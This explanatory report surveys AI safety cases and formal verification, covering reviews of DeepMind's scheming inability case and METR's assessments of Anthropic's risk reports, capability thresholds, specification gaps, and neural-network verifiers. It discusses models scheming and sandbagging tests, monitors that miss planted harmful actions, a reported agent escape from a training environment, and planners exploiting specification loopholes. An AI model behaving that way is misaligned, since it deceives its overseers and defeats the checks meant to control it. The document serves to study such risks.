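In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit inability arguments, which concerned scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. They argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of its situation. Showing that a model lacked either one would therefore rule out severe harm from scheming. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both and concluded that it could not cause such harm.

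*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how Barrett, Bloomfield and four others examined this argument. Each worked on it about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another, then checked its logic, made their own list of ways the model could do harm, and weighed the test results. Because a case's writers naturally tend to look for evidence that supports it, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments for why the evidence might not justify using the model.

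Many of the gaps the reviewers found concern scope. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It was unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and guardrails attached to it. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Gmail. A model with access to those products could do far more damage than one that helps a few researchers.

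The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so it should stop a less skilled model. The reviewers replied by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, the usual checks missed a bad change to a system that could do great damage, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

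Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but losses from CrowdStrike's outage were well above it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Both were accidents, and a saboteur would need some stealth to make a harmful change look innocent. But the accidents make it doubtful that a saboteur must be as stealthy as the best humans.

The tests supported less than DeepMind needed. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. One reason is that a model might sandbag, or fail a test on purpose. Suppose a model without the skill fails a stealth test 99% of the time and a model with it fails 10% of the time. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that the model lacks the skill should be 91% confident after seeing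 it fail. If a skilled model also has a 50% chance of failing on purpose, it fails 55% of the time, and the reviewer should be only 64% confident. The reviewers gave no such numbers themselves because they thought any estimates would be too subjective and the test results overlapped too much.

Another counterargument was that AI systems are harder to oversee than an employee, to which DeepMind compared the model. AI systems work faster, produce more than people can read, and tend to make the same mistake in many places at once. People who check their output get tired and learn to trust it. The last counterargument was that product tests are never enough in aviation or nuclear power, where regulators also examine how the company works.

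Most of the recommendations follow from these gaps. A developer should state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm and the system, and explain how long the case remains valid. It should also state what behaviour would show that the case no longer holds. The reviewers stress this because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to give its models the same abilities that the case assumes they lack. The reviewers also recommend that developers publish safety cases and let trusted outsiders examine confidential evidence under controlled access.

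The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a real decision, which is harsh if it was only research, and they attributed its shortcomings more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. Their own method can also be hard to use in practice, because the review took about four person-months and AI companies often want to release a new model sooner than that.

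### METR agrees for a reason that will not last

In METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's models, an inability argument weakened over several months. METR (2026) first examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

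By June those tests were less informative. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. But METR based this judgement on trends and scattered mistakes, which are weaker evidence than a test the model clearly failed would have been.

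*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

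Although Anthropic's report has arguments about ability, disposition and safeguards, METR's agreement depended mostly on the argument about ability, which is the first to fail as models become more capable. If Anthropic's next models are much more capable and its other evidence has not improved, METR could reach the opposite conclusion about a similar report.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing.

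### Acting on a forecast

A developer that waits until a model has a dangerous ability may not have time to build safeguards against it. Companies therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to take stronger precautions. Google DeepMind's safety framework has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, each with an alert threshold below it. As the external reviewers of its safety case explain, if a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it builds before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

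The gap between the two levels has to be wide enough that a model can't cross it between tests. If DeepMind tests every six months and chose a gap that usually takes nine months to cross, it has a margin of three months. If progress became twice as fast, a model could cross the gap in four and a half months and reach the critical level before the next test.

Something like that acceleration has happened at Anthropic, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers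 go faster. Even those who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which applies if the company observes or expects it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

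Counting expected progress gives a company time to prepare, and it is useful when tests are becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If companies had to wait for a clear test result, a threshold might never take effect. But a forecast gives the company more discretion than a test does. Anthropic both defines the threshold and makes the forecast, and a rival that forecast slower progress from the same data could announce that it had not met a similar threshold.

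### Limits that move

Each of these thresholds binds only the company that set it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits for the whole industry. AI labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.

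Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, careful labs fall behind. They say that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that stopping did real harm to its competitive position (reported by Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A lab could test this, for instance by planting harmful actions in an agent's records and counting how many the monitors catch.

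The proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or include a penalty. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too dismissive of a first draft, since movable limits can still constrain labs if they agree beforehand on the evidence required to move them. Without that agreement, a lab could judge its safeguards sufficient whenever it was ready to train the next model.

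OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put the idea forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text piece by piece and records the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. For n pieces,

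perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity needs no specially written tasks, so testers do not run out of hard questions as METR did with Mythos 5. Any lab can also measure it on the same text.

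But perplexity measures only part of what makes a model capable. Labs first train models to predict text, which lowers perplexity, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can turn a model that writes code into an agent that works alone for days, with little effect on how well it predicts a newspaper article. If labs agreed to limit only perplexity, they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

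A limit on perplexity could push labs towards reinforcement learning, which would be a bad result. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models.

Perplexity also has no natural threshold based on human ability, since even small language models predict text better than people do and are not superintelligent. Perplexity may be useful as a rough sign that a new model is much stronger than the last and needs a new safety case. Evaluators would still need to test separately whether the model can evade monitors or automate research.

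### How likely is "very unlikely"?

Someone who wants formal guarantees may object that these arguments never produce a number. Anthropic's August report describes severe hidden misalignment as very unlikely and calls it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from it. One reader might interpret this as a 1% chance of such misalignment and a 70% chance that the safeguards work, which leaves a risk of 0.3%. Another might interpret it as 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%, more than seven times as much. Both readings are reasonable, and both risks are far above the limits that regulators set for aircraft.

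Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing a personal view, makes the related criticism that AI companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra also thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a good score on an alignment test means that a model is aligned or that training has taught it to pass such tests.

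Ammann defended guaranteed safe AI by arguing that every method rests on assumptions, and supporters of safety cases can reply with the same argument. If engineers are 99% sure that a proof covers the real system, nearly all the risk lies in the remaining 1%, and that 1% is somebody's judgement. The proof's very small risk estimate can then be more misleading than calling failure "unlikely". A safety case at least gives engineers a place to state the doubtful assumption, next to the evidence for it.

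This answer is right that a proof does not remove the need for judgement, but some judgements are much better founded than others. The pharmacists who set the pump's limit at 5 milligrams can draw on the records of thousands of patients, and they would soon hear about a mistake. People who estimate the chance of hidden misalignment have no comparable record of which past estimates were right. A proof can also replace evidence that the AI system could distort, for example by failing a test on purpose, because nothing the system does will change a theorem about the limiter.

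Cotra's remedy is for companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view. This would improve the judgements but not remove the need for them. In their work on the robot maker, Barrett and Bloomfield add that the decision-maker should be able to explain the safety case, predict what would happen if part of it failed, and revise it. They devised tests of this ability but have not yet tried them on anyone.

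One concern is that AI can now write a safety case that looks coherent even though nobody at the company understands it. Machine-written proofs raise a similar worry, but a small program can reject a wrong proof, and no such program exists for an argument that a model is probably honest. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find mistakes that people miss, but if the assessment is wrong about Claude, Claude's review is also less trustworthy.

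## Whether safety can be written down precisely enough to prove

A safety case can claim that a model is probably honest, because people can weigh that claim without an exact definition of honesty. A verifier needs an exact definition, because it checks only what the specification states. Its proof therefore does not cover harms that people forgot to mention or could not describe. Researchers call the difference between what people want and what they have written down the specification gap. Its size depends mostly on what people are trying to rule out.

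### From memory errors to human control

| Specification | What people must define | Facts it depends on | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory errors | Which memory a program may use at each moment | How the processor and operating system handle memory | Almost nowhere |
| No collision | Which kinds of contact count | Braking distances, and how people and vehicles move | How much risk to accept for faster travel |
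| No harmful advice | Harm, and what it means for advice to cause it | The user's health, money and plans | Which outcomes are harmful, and which risks adults may choose |
| No loss of human control | Which people control which decisions | How companies, governments and individuals respond to AI over many years | Who should be in charge, and how much they may delegate |

The rule against memory errors can be written in a few lines. A program may read and write only memory that the operating system has given it and that it has not yet given back. The same rule applies to a chess program and a bank's software. Engineers have more to decide when they want to prove more than memory safety. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, engineers must decide, for instance, whether items have to leave in the order they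 arrived and whether the computer can run out of memory. But engineers can settle these questions themselves because they designed the queue.

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 14 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once, and a pedestrian can step off the kerb in under a second. If the world model included every such possibility, the car could never pass a busy pavement at that speed. As with the delivery robot that had to cross a road, engineers must leave some behaviour out, and deciding what to leave out partly means deciding how much risk people will accept. Rules can also conflict, for example when a car can avoid a cyclist only by crossing a solid line. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules, which makes the priorities explicit, though somebody still has to choose them.

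Harmful advice is much harder to define. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a headache to take ibuprofen. The advice is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with a bleeding ulcer, so the specification needs facts the user may not have mentioned. It also needs a definition of causing harm. One approach compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but somebody has to choose what "otherwise" means. If the chatbot recommends a fairly good treatment when a better one exists, the patient is worse off than with the best advice but better off than with no advice, so whether the chatbot caused harm depends on that choice.

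Dalrymple and colleagues consider a narrower rule that forbids only advice the AI system itself believes is harmful. Engineers would no longer have to model the user's body. But the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes, and a chatbot with mistaken beliefs could still do harm.

Humans may lose control without any single harmful act. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a "gradual disempowerment" in which companies hand decisions to technology they do not understand, because those that refuse lose to their competitors. A trading firm might replace its traders with a program that makes more money, although even its creators cannot explain how. Each step is voluntary and may be sensible, so a rule about single actions would permit them all. A specification would have to cover whole institutions over many years. It would also have to state who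 should keep control, since a user, an AI company and a government may each want the power to overrule the other two.

People can specify some parts of control precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues list AI hardware that has a proven kill switch, works only in one region, or stops after a set time. But a kill switch is of little use if nobody dares to press it, for instance because a hospital now depends on the system.

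### The factory and the fish

Because harm is hard to define, engineers often specify a proxy that is easier to measure and usually goes along with it. Levine's example is a content recommender meant to benefit its users. If its designers measure benefit by time spent on the platform, posts that leave people angry or addicted can score well. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate for a system that is good at planning.

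Suppose a factory pumps waste into a river, and the pump can move up to 50 kilograms every ten minutes. The fish survive if the total is at most 60 kilograms an hour. The factory's meter works only during the first ten minutes of each hour, so the rule allows at most 10 kilograms in that time. Storing waste costs money, so the AI system that plans the releases gets rid of as much as the rule allows.

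A weak planner chooses one rate for the whole hour, a whole number of kilograms from 0 to 50 every ten minutes, so it has 51 possible plans. The rule permits 11 of them, and all 11 are safe because six releases of at most 10 kilograms add up to at most 60. Tests of this planner would therefore never reveal a flaw in the rule.

A stronger planner chooses a separate amount for each of the six periods. It releases 10 kilograms in the first and 50 in each of the others, for a total of 260 kilograms, more than four times what the fish can survive. A verifier would correctly prove that this plan satisfies the rule. The planner can find this plan without knowing anything about fish or meters, because it is the largest release the rule permits. The rule now allows about 3.8 billion plans, and fewer than 2% of them are safe.

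A strong planner can also find rare loopholes. Suppose one permitted plan in 1,000 is harmful and also scores better than every harmless plan. A planner that compares 10 permitted plans at random and takes the best has a 1% chance of choosing a harmful one. If it compares 1,000 plans, the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. To keep the chance at 1% for a planner that compares a million plans, no more than one in 100 million permitted plans could be harmful. A planner that searches intelligently would find a loophole sooner than one that picks at random. A specification that worked for one AI model can therefore fail for its successor on the same task.

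Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. This helps when the harmful incentive comes from the safety rule itself, as when a system tries to maximize a safety score. It does not protect the fish in the factory example, where a planner can satisfy the rule completely and the incentive comes from the cost of storing waste.

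### Rules that forbid more than necessary

The factory could forbid releases above 10 kilograms in any ten minutes. Every permitted plan would then be safe, however strong the planner. This rule is conservative, meaning it also forbids some safe plans, such as releasing 50 kilograms at once and nothing for the rest of the hour. It permits only about 2% of the safe plans, but the factory loses nothing, because one of them releases the full 60 kilograms within the rule.

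Conservative rules block more useful behavior when a system does many kinds of work. One proposal avoids having to define harmful influence by requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world. That might suit a system that only proves theorems, but an assistant that books flights and negotiates with suppliers is useful only because it influences the outside world. Its engineers have to permit some kinds of influence, so they still have to define the harmful kinds.

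Even a conservative rule covers only the harms that somebody thought of. For example, a rule about one pump at a factory will not protect the river if waste can also reach it through a second pipe.

### Specifying the whole car

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can often specify a whole system even when they cannot specify one of its parts. For example, nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, but the rule for a car might be that it never hits an object in its path.

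Engineers can then work out what the camera's neural network has to do. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. It covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while braking, so the network must detect any stationary object in the car's path at least 35 metres away. It does not have to determine whether the object is a pedestrian or a pram.

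This requirement is much clearer than "recognise pedestrians", though somebody still has to show that the network meets it. The car also has to brake for a plastic bag unless engineers define which objects are harmless. Defining them brings back part of the original problem.

A system-level rule works best when people can measure the outcome, such as a distance in metres. It helps much less with a chatbot, because the whole system includes the person who reads the answer and everything that person does next, and the rule has to specify harm itself.

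### Learning the rule from people

An AI system could instead learn a specification from what people choose or approve. Researchers working on this often assume that a reward function, which scores each outcome, can represent a person's preferences, and they try to infer the scores from behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data, even in infinite amounts, cannot identify the scores uniquely. Suppose a woman always walks to work through a park instead of along a main road. She may like trees or dislike traffic, and watching her for ten thousand more mornings would not show which. If she moved to a city whose only quiet streets have no trees, a robot planning her walks would need to know.

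The answer also depends on what the learning program assumes about people. If it assumes that chess players always make the best moves for their goals, it will infer from beginners' mistakes that they want to lose.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is meant to keep the system learning while it works. It models a person and an AI system as players in a game with a shared goal that only the person knows. The system does best by asking questions and using feedback. But the system still needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, so this approach has many of the same problems.

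Learned specifications are easy to extend to new subjects, because they need examples instead of definitions. They are least reliable in situations unlike the examples. A strong planner may steer towards those situations, because a plan that the specification wrongly scores as excellent ranks above one it correctly scores as good. People usually cannot find the mistake by reading the specification, because it consists of a neural network's weights.

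### Faults in verified software

Software gives the clearest evidence of how well people write specifications, because researchers can look for faults in verified programs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for faults in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Kobeissi examined Cryspen's cryptographic libraries (*Verification Theatre*, 2026, which calls the company CE Labs). Ye, Lou and colleagues audited 43 software projects, each with specifications and a reference program meant to satisfy them (*Vero*, 2026). AI agents had drafted or translated both, and people had reviewed the results.

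| Study | Faults | Where they lay |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | 16 | 11 in unproved connecting code, 3 in verification tools, 2 in specifications |
| Kobeissi | 13 | 9 in unverified code, 4 in verified specification and proof code |
| Ye and colleagues | 38 | 36 in specifications or translated definitions, 2 mismatches with a reference program |

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols, the complicated rules that keep the copies consistent. Unverified systems have many such mistakes, so the proofs had helped. Most of the faults they found were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server, for example, was written on the assumption that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived.

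The two specification faults caused no crashes or wrong answers, which makes this kind of fault hard to notice. One concerned IronFleet, a system that carries out each request only once even if the network delivers it twice. Its specification did not require this, so the verifier still accepted the program after the researchers changed seven lines to switch the protection off. A bank using the changed version could pay the same bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the property part of what they had promised. Experts on a well-studied problem therefore disagreed about what the specification should contain.

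The tool faults could also give false confidence. One tool reported success whenever the prover it relied on crashed, even for programs that asserted something false. Testers have found faults in other verification tools too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* mentions fifty in Frama-C, which analyses C programs.

Studies of compilers have found that proofs work well where engineers apply them. According to *QED at Large*, a testing program found 79 bugs in the GCC compiler and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traced the bugs people have found in CompCert to its specification and to parts that users must trust without proof. Most were in the last step, which prints the assembly instructions.

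*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found mistakes, some of them years old, in the specifications that Amazon Web Services had used to verify some of its C code. In one case, engineers had replaced a function with a simplified stand-in to make the proof manageable, and a mistake in the stand-in hid an error in the specification. Another specification mistake led Amazon to audit the code, which uncovered many related problems.

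In February 2026, Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, started a public dispute about what "verified" covers by publishing five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. By June, Kobeissi had listed 13 vulnerabilities, four of them in the verified specifications and proofs. One was a wrong constant in the formal description of an encryption method, so a program that copied the constant would satisfy the specification despite the error.

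None of these counts is a failure rate, because the researchers chose which systems to examine and how hard to look. The counts probably understate the share of specification faults, because people notice a crashed server more readily than a missing requirement.

### When AI drafts the specification

After working on the proof of an operating-system kernel, Baumann, Beckert and colleagues had already called specification "the new bottleneck" in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012). AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, as Anthropic and Theorem showed with their 123 libraries. The last remedy is to have AI draft the specifications too and have people audit them.

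AI-written specifications are already good at finding bugs. *Specula* (2026) describes an AI tool that models software and searches the model for errors. The tool found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Its developers reported 89, and the systems' maintainers have confirmed 68 so far. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents decide what to specify and then prove it, with almost no human labour. The agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three projects and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

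An imperfect specification is still useful for finding bugs, because people can check each reported bug and discard the false ones. But if a specification used in a proof is too weak, the proof succeeds and people get no warning of the weakness.

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, collected examples of this. In one test, Claude had to specify how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. It essentially reproduced the specification from a research paper on the general method. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. In the same test, specifications by leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

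In another example, an AI model translated a false claim into Lean. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 45. The model required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the Lean version of the claim was provable.

Careful reviewers still miss some of these mistakes, although a person who knows to look for one can spot it in a single line. After people had reviewed the specifications in *Vero*, AI agents tried to prove that the specifications were contradictory or impossible to satisfy, or that the reference programs violated them. The agents exposed 38 faults in nine of the 43 projects. Eighteen were mistranslations, 16 of them in a single project, and 17 were missing conditions. In one project, reviewers had missed a contradiction whose proof comes down to one line. One rule required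 a decoder to reject every character in a certain range, and another required it to accept the equals sign, which lies in that range.

Two agents did this work. One found 33 of the faults and the other found 30, with 25 in common. If their successes were independent, the total number of such faults would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, and the agents together would have missed about two. The real number could be higher, because AI models tend to miss the same things. The audit also cannot detect a specification that is true but too weak, like IronFleet's.

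Researchers can look for weak specifications by planting faults in a program. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may be missing a requirement. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this, and *MutDafny* (2025) tested the idea on 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. But the method can only reveal requirements that the original program already meets, so engineers cannot use it to specify harmless advice unless they start with a chatbot that reliably gives it.

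When AI writes specifications and proofs, people can concentrate on auditing the top-level requirements and the trusted facts the proofs rely on, instead of every line. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that received only the top-level requirements for cryptographic code and a library of trusted facts. It wrote the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, for $467. A mistake in an internal specification may make the final proof fail, but it cannot change what the top-level requirements mean.

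Top-level requirements become harder to write as people interact more directly with the software. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state exactly what an engine must do, but not what makes a seat good.

AI can help here by finding situations where two draft specifications give different answers, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. People can then judge a concrete case instead of a formula. For example, they could decide whether a car should cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. This works less well when people cannot judge the case either. Few reviewers could tell whether a plan to automate a government department would leave citizens with less control in 20 years. A capable AI system that drafts the specifications might also choose which cases reviewers see, so reviewers would need another source of cases.

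### What would show that specifications can scale

Researchers could test whether specifications can scale by attacking them. Proving more theorems would not show this, because AI can prove weak statements in bulk. In the test, researchers would give an AI system a finished specification and a simulated setting, and reward it for plans that satisfy the specification but that people judge harmful. They would then repeat the attack with more capable systems. If each new system searched harder but found no new kind of loophole, the specification would be scaling with capability. The factory's rule, for example, would fail as soon as a planner could vary the release within the hour.

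Researchers could measure how well people audit specifications by planting mistakes in them. Suppose they hide 100 mistakes in a specification, and the auditors find 90 of them along with 45 that nobody planted. If the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the real ones, there were about 50 real mistakes and about five remain. Researchers could repeat the test with specifications of ten, a hundred and a thousand pages. If the auditors' success rate fell steadily as the specifications got longer, AI-written drafts would be growing faster than people could check them.

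Separate teams could also write specifications for the same system, and a program could search for cases where the specifications conflict. The teams could then correct any oversights. Conflicts that remained after discussion would show where people want different things, which better specification languages cannot resolve.

The most convincing evidence would come from real use. Engineers could publish a specification for a fleet of delivery robots before the fleet starts work, then count the accidents that happened even though every robot met the specification. They could then give the robots harder jobs and see whether such accidents became more common. For harmful advice or loss of human control, researchers would first need a specification complete enough to test in any of these ways.

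## Whether proofs about neural networks can keep pace with their size

After people agree on a specification, a verifier has to check that the system meets it, which is especially hard if the system is a neural network. Programmers divide ordinary software into parts that each have a purpose, and a proof can be divided the same way. A neural network is a long series of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Training sets its parameters, the numbers used in those calculations, and nobody can say why most of them have the values they do.

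Researchers have still proved properties of many networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual contest between verifiers in which the largest network had 138 million parameters, whereas language models can have hundreds of billions.

### Two inputs and two ReLUs

A tiny network shows where the difficulty comes from. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

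ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The specification is that the output never goes above 1.5. The specification holds because the output is the distance between the two inputs, which is at most 1.

The simplest way to look for a proof is interval bound propagation. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest values that each step of the calculation could produce, using only the range from the step before. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1. The second does too, so the verifier concludes that their sum is between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the limit of 1.5.

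Intervals fail here because they bound each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same inputs. The first ReLU gives 1 only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second ReLU then gives 0.

The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. These cases cover every input, and the output is at most 1 in both, so the specification holds.

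Linear bounds can prove it without any splitting. For any number z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the formula still records how each ReLU depends on them. But the line is an over-approximation, so when the inputs are equal, it still allows an output of 1, although the real output is 0. In a network with many layers, this looseness can build up until the bound is useless. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers more precise methods, which replace intervals with shapes called zonotopes and polyhedra. These preserve more of the relations between values but take more computation.

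### Why the number of cases doubles

A ReLU is "on" if it passes its input through and "off" if it outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed which ReLUs are on, the rest of the calculation is linear, and its highest value is easy to find. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is 1,024 for ten ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Many patterns may be impossible. The tiny network has two ReLUs, which would allow four patterns, but they are never both on. A larger network could compare n separate pairs of inputs in the same way. Either number in a pair can be larger regardless of the other pairs, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. The verifier can deal with one pair at a time if the network only adds up the n results, but it may have to check every combination if later layers mix the results in complicated ways.

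No known method avoids this for all networks, because a network, like the policies Yao considered, can encode any logical formula. But the worst case is not typical. The competition includes a set of 100 problems made by rewriting such formulas, with up to 100 variables, as networks. Four tools solved all of them.

Modern verifiers use a method called branch and bound to reduce the number of cases. They compute bounds first, split a case only when its bounds are too loose, and then compute tighter bounds for each half. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that complete methods scale poorly, whereas incomplete ones can handle larger networks.

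### Aircraft advice, from days to seconds

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) describes a verifier for networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could analyse. Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that recommends turns based on five numbers. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. One property they checked is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not report that the way is clear.

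Reluplex looks for a violation of a property and proves the property if none exists. It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent and corrects them later.

In the tiny network, Reluplex would search for an output above 1.5. It might start with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and assign the ReLUs outputs of 1 and 0.6. These total 1.6, but the second ReLU has an input of −1, so it should output 0. Correcting its output lowers the total to 1. Raising its input to 0.6 instead would make x₂ larger than x₁, which turns the first ReLU off. If repairs keep failing, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, with the ReLU on or off, and finds that neither allows an output above 1.5. Often it can finish without splitting on most of the ReLUs.

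The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. The tools proved the property for 139 combinations and found counterexamples for the other 47, meaning inputs for which the network violates the property. Some of this progress comes from graphics processors (GPUs), which can compute bounds for many cases at once.

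### The largest network has been there since 2022

α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part. The table shows its results on networks of different sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | False | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The simulated drone's flight is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
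| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is suitable for given ranges of position and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label if its pixels change slightly | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | Planned settings stay close to the grid's limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | An image keeps its label if its pixels change slightly | 127 | 33 | 40 |
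| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label if chosen pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
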